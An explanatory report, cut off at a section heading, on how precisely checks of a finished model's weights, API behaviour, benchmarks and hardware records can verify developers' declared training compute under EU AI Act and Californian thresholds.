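# Can checks on a finished AI model verify that its developer reported training compute honestly?

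## What are compute thresholds, and how is a reported figure checked?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation written into a law. A company that uses more than that amount to train an AI model has extra duties. The company itself reports how much it used, so a regulator needs a way to check whether the reported figure is true.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually adjusts them as the model processes text, which software has first split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. The totals are large enough that they are usually written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of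 ten, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took ten times as much computation as one trained with 10^25.

The H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many of the large models of 2024 and 2025, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about a month, and about ten months for 10^26.

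Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capacity to do harm, so that they can single out the most dangerous models, preferably before anyone can use them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for using it. More compute has tended to mean more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training and knows it before release. The amount tracks cost, so the duties fall mostly on firms that can afford them. And outsiders can check it, at least in principle, without seeing trade secrets. They also concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation while answering a question. They advise using a threshold only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models. This report examines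 the claim that outsiders can check the figure, which is hard to substantiate.

### The thresholds and their status

The European Union's AI Act uses two compute thresholds, which differ in legal weight. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will normally treat a model above this threshold as "general-purpose" if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright policy duties. The threshold is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose, nor does a system that only transcribes speech, but a model below the threshold can still count if it is broadly capable.

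Article 51(2) of the Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that the damage could spread across the EU market. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, so a provider that underreports its compute could still face these duties. But underreporting would remove the automatic trigger, and the Commission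 would have to build a case from other evidence.

A relative threshold also applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Understating the original model's compute therefore lowers the threshold for everyone who modifies it.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaking them since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the provisions on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology makes that necessary, but no change had been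 reported by December 2026.

The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, both in the document itself and on the European Commission's download page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives their publication date as 18 July 2026 and, further down, as 28 April 2026, which would suggest a new edition. The first date looks like a slip of one year. The second has no obvious explanation, but the content the firm describes matches the 2025 text.

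The compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than that amount, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states took the figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

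A model trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations is therefore subject to all the European duties and none of the Californian ones. The two laws also count different work towards the total. The AI Act uses "cumulative" compute, which includes some work done outside the main training run.

### How a developer arrives at its figure

No meter on a data centre wall shows FLOP. A developer calculates the number, and there are two usual ways of doing it.

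One starts from the model. For an ordinary language model the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The six comes from what happens to each weight for each token. On the way forward through the model, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much, which makes four more.

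Both P and D are easy to miscount. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. For these models, P should include only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is below the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly put the model above the threshold, at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

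D has to count a token each time the model trains on it. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission works through eight small models without naming them. The developer of one had only 61 billion tokens of text and trained the model on them 164 times, so D for that model is 10 trillion. A developer who entered the dataset's size instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

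The same list shows that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower European threshold. Model C has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but comes out above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 900 for Model A. Anyone who holds a finished model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is harder to determine.

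The other way starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieved. U is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The developer can measure U, but an outsider has to guess it.

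Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model to try both on, because Meta published nearly everything the formulas need. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gave the same total. The simple formula leaves out the attention step, in which the model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The compute this step needs depends on the length of the text and on the model's width (how many numbers represent a token inside it). For stretches of 8,192 tokens and a model with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% if one counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, and about 8% if one counts them all. That puts the total between 3.9 and 4.1 × 10^25, and a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 falls inside this range. The correction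 is small for a model this wide, but longer stretches of text would increase it.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and Meta reported utilisation of roughly 38% to 43%. At 40%:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method gives a total about 16% higher than the simple formula does. The two results are this close in large part because Meta published its utilisation. If we instead used the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be 5.5 × 10^25, about 45% above the simple count. All these figures fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice of method doesn't affect how the law treats this model.

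As a rule of thumb, people who estimate compute expect the two methods to agree within a factor of 2, but one of the Commission's own examples seems to be an exception. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters. The Commission takes 370,000 H100-hours from its model card, assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the other formula, 6 × P × D, the model must have processed about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, which is three times as many as any other model on the list and hard to believe. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, whose card gives the same number of chip-hours and at most 9 trillion tokens. If that is the model, the formula gives about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold. The gap could have arisen without false reporting. Meta trained the small model partly on the outputs of larger ones,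 and running those may have taken up some of the chip time. The real utilisation may also have been far below 50%.

The European Commission expects fairly strict accuracy from providers. Paragraph 123 of the guidelines, in the annex to document C(2025) 5045, lets a provider use any method if the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin exists because some providers have to estimate before training has finished. The guidelines are not binding, so the 30% margin describes how the Commission intends to enforce the Act and is not part of the Act itself.

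A developer with its own logs should easily be able to estimate its compute to within 30%, at least for the main training run. But with a 30% margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have trained a model at 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The same could be true of any good-faith report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. To show that a figure is false rather than imprecise, a regulator has to find a discrepancy clearly larger than 30%.

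### Understated figures and undeclared models

Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared compute and searching for undeclared training runs as separate problems. Checks on a finished model apply to the first problem, where the regulator knows about the model but doubts the reported figure, because a regulator can't examine a model it doesn't know exists.

Failing to declare a training run can amount to understating its compute. Under the AI Act, only providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations have to notify, so a company that releases a large model without notifying has in effect declared that the model is below the threshold. If the model is above it, the company has understated its compute. The regulator can still examine the model, because it is on the market, and can ask for the technical documentation, which has to cover the computational resources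 used. A run is truly undeclared only if the resulting model stays inside the company or goes into service without anyone outside recognising it as new. Tests on finished models cannot find such a run, but records of chips and electricity might.

One method Erben and colleagues discuss for verifying declared figures is concordance, which means asking for the inputs to both formulas and checking whether the results match. Suppose a developer had trained a model like Llama 3.1 405B and wanted to report a figure under the European threshold. It could claim 3.9 trillion tokens, a quarter of the true number, and the simple formula would give 9.5 × 10^24. But if it reported the true chip-hours, the two totals would match only at a utilisation of under 9%, and an auditor who knows that 40% is normal would question that. A more careful developer would also divide the chip-hours by four, so that both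 formulas gave the same false total.

Concordance therefore catches mistakes and obvious lies, but to catch a carefully constructed lie, a regulator needs evidence that the developer did not write. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, in which civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use.

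Some of that evidence lies in the model itself, and three checks draw on it:

- With the weights in hand, an inspector can count the parameters exactly and then look for signs of how long the developer trained them.
- Through an API, the interface by which paying customers send queries to a model on the developer's servers, a tester can try to infer the model's size from its speed, its price and the details of its answers.
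- With benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, an analyst can compare the model with others whose training compute is public and read off the amount that usually goes with such results.

The remaining evidence lies with other companies or in physical plant, and it bears on the chips and hours of the hardware formula:

- Billing records from a cloud company show how many chip-hours the developer rented, and when.
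- A chip inventory sets a ceiling on the computation that the developer could have done on its own machines in a given period.
- Power records show how much electricity a data centre drew, and so roughly how many chips were running and for how long.

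## How precise does a check have to be?

None of these checks gives an exact figure. An inspector might estimate from a model's weights that its training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true amount was half or twice that. How much such an error matters depends on how close the model's training compute is to a threshold and on the legal consequences of exceeding it.

### The error factor

The error factor, written k, expresses the precision of different checks on one scale. A check has an error factor of k if there is a 90% probability that the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate times k. If k is 2 and the estimate is 3 × 10^25, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1.5 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25.

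The range multiplies and divides because an estimate of training compute is itself a product. An analyst multiplies parameters by tokens, or chips by hours, and an error in any of them carries through to the total. Logarithms turn products into sums, and the sum of many small independent errors tends to follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. So assume that errors are normal in log10. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, which gives a standard deviation of

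σ = log10(k) / 1.645

This is 0.18 for k = 2 and 0.61 for k = 10.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP and, before the check, considers every amount of compute equally likely on a logarithmic scale (a flat prior). There is then a 5% chance that the true value is below the estimate divided by k. The regulator can therefore be 95% sure of a breach only if the estimate is at least k times the threshold, or 10^26 FLOP when k = 10. With the same k, an estimate of 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold, would leave about one chance in eight that the model is below the threshold.

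Showing that a developer understated its compute takes a little more work. The regulator now compares the estimate with the declared figure and has to decide how often it is willing to flag an honest developer. At the conventional rate of 5%, it flags anyone whose estimate is more than k times the declared figure. But a developer whose true compute is exactly k times the declared figure has an even chance of escaping, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. To catch 80% of such cases, the true value has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. If R is the ratio of true to declared compute, then

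log10(R) = 1.645σ + 0.842σ ≈ 1.51 × log10(k)

and so R = k^1.51. This ratio is the detectable understatement.

| Error factor k | Estimate needed to be 95% sure of a breach of 10^25 | Detectable understatement | True compute detectable behind a declaration just under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.5x | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.9x | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 5.3x | 5.3 × 10^25 |
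| 10 | 10^26 | 32x | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 30 | 3 × 10^26 | about 170x | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The top row is close to the 30% accuracy that the European Commission expects of providers' own figures, and an outsider is unlikely to be more accurate. Further down the table, the detectable understatement grows faster than k. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model like Llama 3.1 405B and declares a quarter of its compute. A check with k = 2 would flag this developer 95% of the time. The rate falls to 67% with k = 3, 26% with k = 10 and 16% with k = 30, which is not far above the 5% rate at which the same check flags honest developers.

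The table is a best case, because large errors are probably more common than a normal curve predicts. If the usual factor-of-2 agreement between the two formulas meant k = 2, a tenfold gap between them would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. Yet the Commission's Model H seems to have a gap of nearly that size. Large gaps come from wrong assumptions, such as counting chip-hours spent on other work, and a normal curve fitted to the ordinary small errors gives such gaps almost no probability.

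Erben and colleagues suggest a much more forgiving rule, under which a more than tenfold difference between the two totals a provider declares would be evidence of non-compliance. With k = 2, this rule would almost never flag an honest provider, even allowing for a few odd cases. But a provider that falsified one of the totals would have to understate it by a factor of about 14 before the rule had an 80% chance of catching the falsification.

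### Why most flags could be wrong

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, a check can flag more honest developers than dishonest ones, because most developers are presumably honest. Suppose 100 developers declare their compute honestly and two understate theirs by exactly the detectable amount. On average, the check flags five of the honest developers and 1.6 of the dishonest ones, so about three-quarters of those flagged are honest.

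A more precise check lets the regulator detect smaller understatements, but it does not change these numbers by itself, because the regulator has set the false-alarm rate at 5%. Choosing 1% instead would mean one wrong flag for every 1.6 right ones, but it would raise the detectable understatement from k^1.51 to k^1.93. For a check with k = 3, that is a rise from 5.3-fold to 8.3-fold, and for k = 10, from 32-fold to more than 80-fold.

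Nobody knows how many developers understate their compute. If ten did instead of two, most flags would be correct. But if dishonesty is rare, most flagged developers are honest, so a single flag justifies little more than a request for training logs. An honest developer can answer that request without much trouble, whereas a fine or a public accusation would do it far more harm.

### How many models are near the thresholds?

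Imprecise checks would do little harm if every model's training compute were far above or far below a threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They project that the total compute available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They divide that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and run the calculation a thousand times with varied assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

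| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes a similar forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projecting around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The uncertainty is also large. Epoch AI's cautious and aggressive scenarios for the start of 2027 give about 10 and 80 models. Erben and colleagues' own projections of the number above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to about 2,000.

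Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because they had also used those years to build the method. The forecast is also hard to compare with actual counts. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI has since listed 33 disclosed models at or above 10^25, only about three more, so its list probably dates from later in 2025. The forecast for the end of that year was 32 to 64. We can't use the list to check the forecast for 2026.

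When a developer has published neither its model's size nor the hardware it used, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores. The count of models near the threshold therefore depends partly on one of the checks whose precision is in doubt.

The forecast is more useful for estimating how closely models are spaced in training compute. Kumar and Manning expect about seven new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run, 15 within one order and 22 within one and a half. That is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, with about 15 new models a year for each factor of ten. If the same spread continues down to 10^25, we can work out how many developers could misreport their compute undetected because of a check's error.

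With k = 2, a developer whose true total is between 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25 could declare a figure just under the threshold and escape detection more than 20% of the time. About seven new models a year would fall in that range. The number rises to about 11 with k = 3 and about 23 with k = 10. The median forecast is that 32 new models will cross 10^25 during 2026, so with k = 10, developers could under-report roughly seven in ten of them and have a more than 20% chance of escaping detection each time.

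The check would also fail to clear honest developers whose models are just below the threshold. If k = 10, a regulator can be 95% sure that a model is below 10^25 only when the estimate is below 10^24. About 15 new models a year fall between those two figures, and probably more, because the database misses many smaller models. These models would remain under suspicion whatever their developers had declared.

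Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, mainly so that the regulator has fewer models to assess. On the median forecast, that would have cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But there would be just as many models within a factor of two or three of the new threshold as there were around the old one.

### How much precision does the law need?

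A threshold can tolerate more error if it triggers a modest duty than if it triggers a severe one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, base their case for thresholds on this point. (Lennart Heim is also a co-author of the study by Erben and colleagues.) Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what it can do, which in turn correlates with the risk it poses, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for the developer and the regulator to examine. The results should then determine which costly precautions the developer must take.

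They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is easy to measure and roughly tracks the risks legislators care about, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 45 million.

If the threshold is only a filter, a rough check may be enough. Heim and Koessler say that even the exact method of counting compute is not critical while the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months of growth, and a tenfold error about 20 months. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If so, two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do, and measuring either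 total to within 30% would be of little use.

This argument works better for choosing a threshold than for enforcing one. Even if 10^25 FLOP is only a rough proxy for danger, a developer just above it has legal duties that a developer just below it does not. If developers learn that the regulator can't reliably detect a fivefold understatement, the threshold for dishonest developers is in practice 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while their honest competitors still bear the cost of complying at 10^25. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the AI Act's duties to mitigate risks and secure models may seem like more than a filter should trigger. They want the Act's codes of practice to make the required precautions depend on test results.

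Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute tracks risk too poorly even for this. Better data and training methods have let small models overtake far larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Developers can also improve a model's answers with extra computation after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. And no legislator has explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. If Hooker is right, there is little reason to spend money on checking training compute precisely.

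The comparison of Aya 23 with BLOOM is weaker evidence than it seems, because BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024. It shows that developers learned to do more with less compute, but a developer in 2024 could still get better results by using more. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts average performance across many tasks, though only weakly, and that it is unreliable for any single task. Hooker's complaint that almost no deployed model met the thresholds was fair in 2024, but the April 2025 count found 30 models above the European threshold. Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Their dispute with Hooker is over whether such a proxy is good enough for a filter.

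*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of advanced AI, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Three of the four also require a licence or monitoring for training above a hundredth of the cap.

Enforcing a ban takes far more precision than enforcing a duty to notify. Suppose the cap is 10^27 and the check has k = 10. To be 95% sure that a model broke the cap, an inspector needs an estimate of at least 10^28, and to be 95% sure that it did not, an estimate below 10^26. The hundredfold range in between is unresolved. With no agreement in force, nearly 80 models would fall in that range by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. With k = 1.3, the unresolved range would shrink to a factor of 1.7.

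The lower line helps catch the most extreme evasion. A developer that wanted to exceed the cap and escape all supervision would have to understate its compute at least a hundredfold, and any check with k below about 20 would detect that at least 80% of the time. But a developer that already has a licence only has to understate its compute by enough to appear below the cap, which is a small amount if the overrun is small.

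Checks on a finished model also come too late to stop a violation of a training ban. A regulator who finds an undeclared model above the European threshold can still require its provider to test it, but under a ban the model was never supposed to exist. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and chip tracking, which could reveal a prohibited run while it is still going on.

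### Triggers that need less measurement

A law could avoid some of these difficulties by using a different trigger, such as company revenue. California already uses revenue alongside compute, with a $500 million limit for the heavier duties. Auditors and tax authorities routinely check revenue, and an error of even 30% in a large company's accounts would be a scandal, so k for revenue is practically 1 by the standards of compute estimates.

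But revenue is a weaker indicator than compute of what a company has built. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about prices. A start-up can pay that with investors' money before it has earned anything. It could also release its model for free and never reach the revenue limit. A revenue limit alone would also catch large firms that train nothing dangerous. California avoids this by imposing its heavier duties only on developers above both the compute and revenue limits, but a developer that understates its compute then escapes those duties too, even if its accounts are accurate.

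Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run to date, so that it covers, say, every model within a factor of ten of that run. This would give a regulator a steady workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps rising. Erben and colleagues list several drawbacks. Developers could not plan ahead with confidence, because a rival's next model might change the threshold. A leading laboratory could time its disclosures to shift the threshold in its own favour. A threshold that rises with the largest run would also miss smaller models that match last year's best through more efficient training.

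A relative threshold also needs more measurement, if anything, because the regulator has to estimate both the model's total and the largest run's, and the error of their ratio combines the two errors. If the errors are independent and each check has the same error factor k, the ratio has an error factor of k^1.41, so a factor of 3 becomes 4.7 and a factor of 10 becomes about 26. Some of the error would cancel if the same method overestimated both models' compute by a similar factor, but a regulator could not count on that when different companies had built them.

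Hooker would go further by ranking models on an index of several measures, including compute, and giving extra scrutiny to the top 5% to 10%. This cutoff would move as new models came out. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The top 5% to 10% of those would have been 16 to 32 models, and about 30 models were above the EU's fixed compute threshold at the time.

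An index would spread the risk of error over several measures, but some of them are easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might lower its score on a benchmark to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable. Ranking also requires fine distinctions at the cut-off. If 15 models were spread evenly over a factor of ten in compute, each would have used on average only about 17% more than the one below it, and no outside check is likely to put the 15th and 16th in the right order. Getting that order wrong would do less harm than missing a tenfold understatement, since the two models used nearly the same compute, but the developer of the model wrongly ranked 15th would have good grounds to appeal.

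## How closely do a model's weights reveal its training compute?

Training compute, C, is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An inspector who has the weights can count P but has to estimate D. Developers have trained models of the same size on token counts that differ sixfold, so nearly all the error in the compute estimate comes from D.

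### Counting the parameters

A released model normally comes with a configuration file that gives its number of layers, its width and, for a mixture-of-experts model, how many parallel blocks each token passes through. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in February 2026, has 256 of these blocks and uses eight per token, so only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active. The inspector can confirm these settings by running the model, which works properly only if they are correct.

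Some small ambiguities remain, such as whether to count the parameters in a language model's embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model only looks up rows and does no arithmetic on the table, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out, so strictly these parameters should not count toward the compute estimate. The table in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). This makes 1.3 billion parameters, or about 5% of the model. The share is 11% in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and negligible in very large models.

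A developer can also change a model's size partway through training. To make Falcon 3 10B, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, expanded it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on 2 trillion more. Training took about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, but an inspector who applied the formula to the finished model would get 9.6 × 10^23, which is about 36% too high. The error can be much larger for models that inherit weights from other models. For a model trained from scratch at a fixed size, P adds only a few percent to the error.

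### Guessing the number of tokens

The table lists nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The figures come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal website that quotes developers' own statements up to February 2026. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a similar list that ends in July 2025, has the same figures for the two models in both lists. The last column shows how many tokens a model of each size would need to reach the European threshold.

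| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) | 17 | 22 | 1,300 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba, May 2025) | 22 | 36 | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 76 |
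| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 |
| OLMo 3 32B (Allen AI, November 2025) | 32 | 6 | 190 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 52 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, November 2025) | 13 | 17 | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 128 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, December 2025) | 3.5 | 25 | 7,100 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 476 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 32 | 30.5 | 950 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 52 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, February 2026) | 40 | 28.5 | 710 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 42 |

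Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 have the same number of active parameters. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which doubled the compute. An inspector who only counted parameters would estimate the same training compute for both models.

Using a typical token total as the guess for D, regardless of the model's size, works better than multiplying P by a typical number of tokens per parameter. Token totals vary by a factor of only six across the table, while the number of tokens per parameter varies by a factor of about 185. Developers tend to assemble one large dataset and train everything on it, as Alibaba did with the whole Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion.

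The geometric mean of the token totals for these nine models is about 20 trillion, and the standard deviation of log10(D) is 0.23. By the formula from the previous section, guessing the total gives an error factor of k = 2.4, or about 3 after allowing for the small sample. Guessing from tokens per parameter gives k = 11, or 18 with the same allowance. Guessing the total also gives a k of about 3 for the fifteen models in the two lists that date from 2025 and early 2026 and have more than ten billion parameters, counting the Qwen3 family as one.

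The figure of 3 is probably too optimistic, for two reasons. First, the typical total changes quickly, so the inspector needs recent models for comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025. Second, small models vary more. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists four models with 3 billion parameters trained on between 1 and 15 trillion tokens. Their estimated training compute ranges from 1.8 × 10^22 to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so they fall on both sides of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

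The sample also contains only developers who published their token counts, which some no longer do. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found no total for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B. To estimate Qwen3.5's compute, *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, assumed the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba had reported for Qwen3. Both groups could have downloaded the weights, but they could not have determined the token counts from them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how Epoch grades its figures, uses 90% ranges of 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold. It puts Grok-1, a 2023 model from xAI, in the 31-fold group, even though xAI released the weights.

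The rule that turns k = 3 into a detectable understatement of 5.3-fold holds only if the estimate rises with the true compute. A guess from typical totals is the same whether the developer used 15 trillion tokens or 36 trillion, so the inspector can only object when a developer declares an unusually low total. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off would be about 7 trillion tokens, which would wrongly flag OLMo 3. A developer that declares 15 trillion will never be flagged, however many tokens it used.

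### A model with 70 billion parameters

Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion parameters. There are several real ones. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, had 1.4 trillion training tokens, Meta's Llama 2 70B had 2 trillion in 2023, and Llama 3 70B had 15 trillion in 2024. No developer has reported using 36 trillion for a dense model of this size, but Alibaba used that many for a dense model of 32 billion parameters. The formula gives:

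- 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for 1.4 trillion tokens
- 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens
- 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for 36 trillion tokens

The three files would be the same size and could have identical configuration files, but the last model would be above the European threshold. A model of this size crosses the threshold at 23.8 trillion tokens, and four of the nine models in the table were trained on more than that. A developer that used 36 trillion tokens could therefore appear to be below the threshold by declaring any total between about 7 and 23.8 trillion, and the model's size would not make the claim look odd.

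In one real case, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 without a token count. The model has 123 billion parameters, so its training would have crossed 10^25 FLOP at 13.6 trillion tokens. It would fall below that threshold if Mistral used as many tokens as Alibaba did for Qwen2-72B a month earlier (7 trillion) or Google did for Gemma 2 27B (13 trillion), but above it if Mistral used as many as Meta did for Llama 3.1 (15.6 trillion). Epoch AI lists the model at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 29 trillion tokens, but the weights could not have shown whether it crossed the threshold.

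### What the parameter count can settle

The weights firmly establish how much compute each training token required, and therefore how many tokens the model would have needed to cross a compute threshold. Whether the developer used that many is a judgement about plausibility, which is easy for some model sizes.

The largest total in the tracker is about 40 trillion tokens, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A model trained on that many tokens needs about 42 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a model with fewer is probably below the threshold. An inspector can be nearly certain of this for a model like Nemotron 3 Nano, which would need 476 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. GLM-5 is less certain, because it would have needed 46% more tokens than Zhipu AI reported. The 42-billion cutoff will fall as datasets grow. *Limite 1B* notes that unverified claims about the Qwen3.5 family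 imply totals above 36 trillion tokens for some of its models.

At the other end, a model with more than about 240 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP with fewer than 7 trillion tokens. To claim that it was below the threshold, its developer would have to declare a suspiciously low token count, as in the earlier example of a model like Llama 3.1 405B with a claimed 3.9 trillion tokens. Such a low count is possible, but it would justify asking for the training logs. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, was trained on only 0.38 trillion tokens in 2022.

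Between about 42 and 240 billion active parameters, the model could be on either side, and the inspector needs evidence about D.

### Working back from the loss

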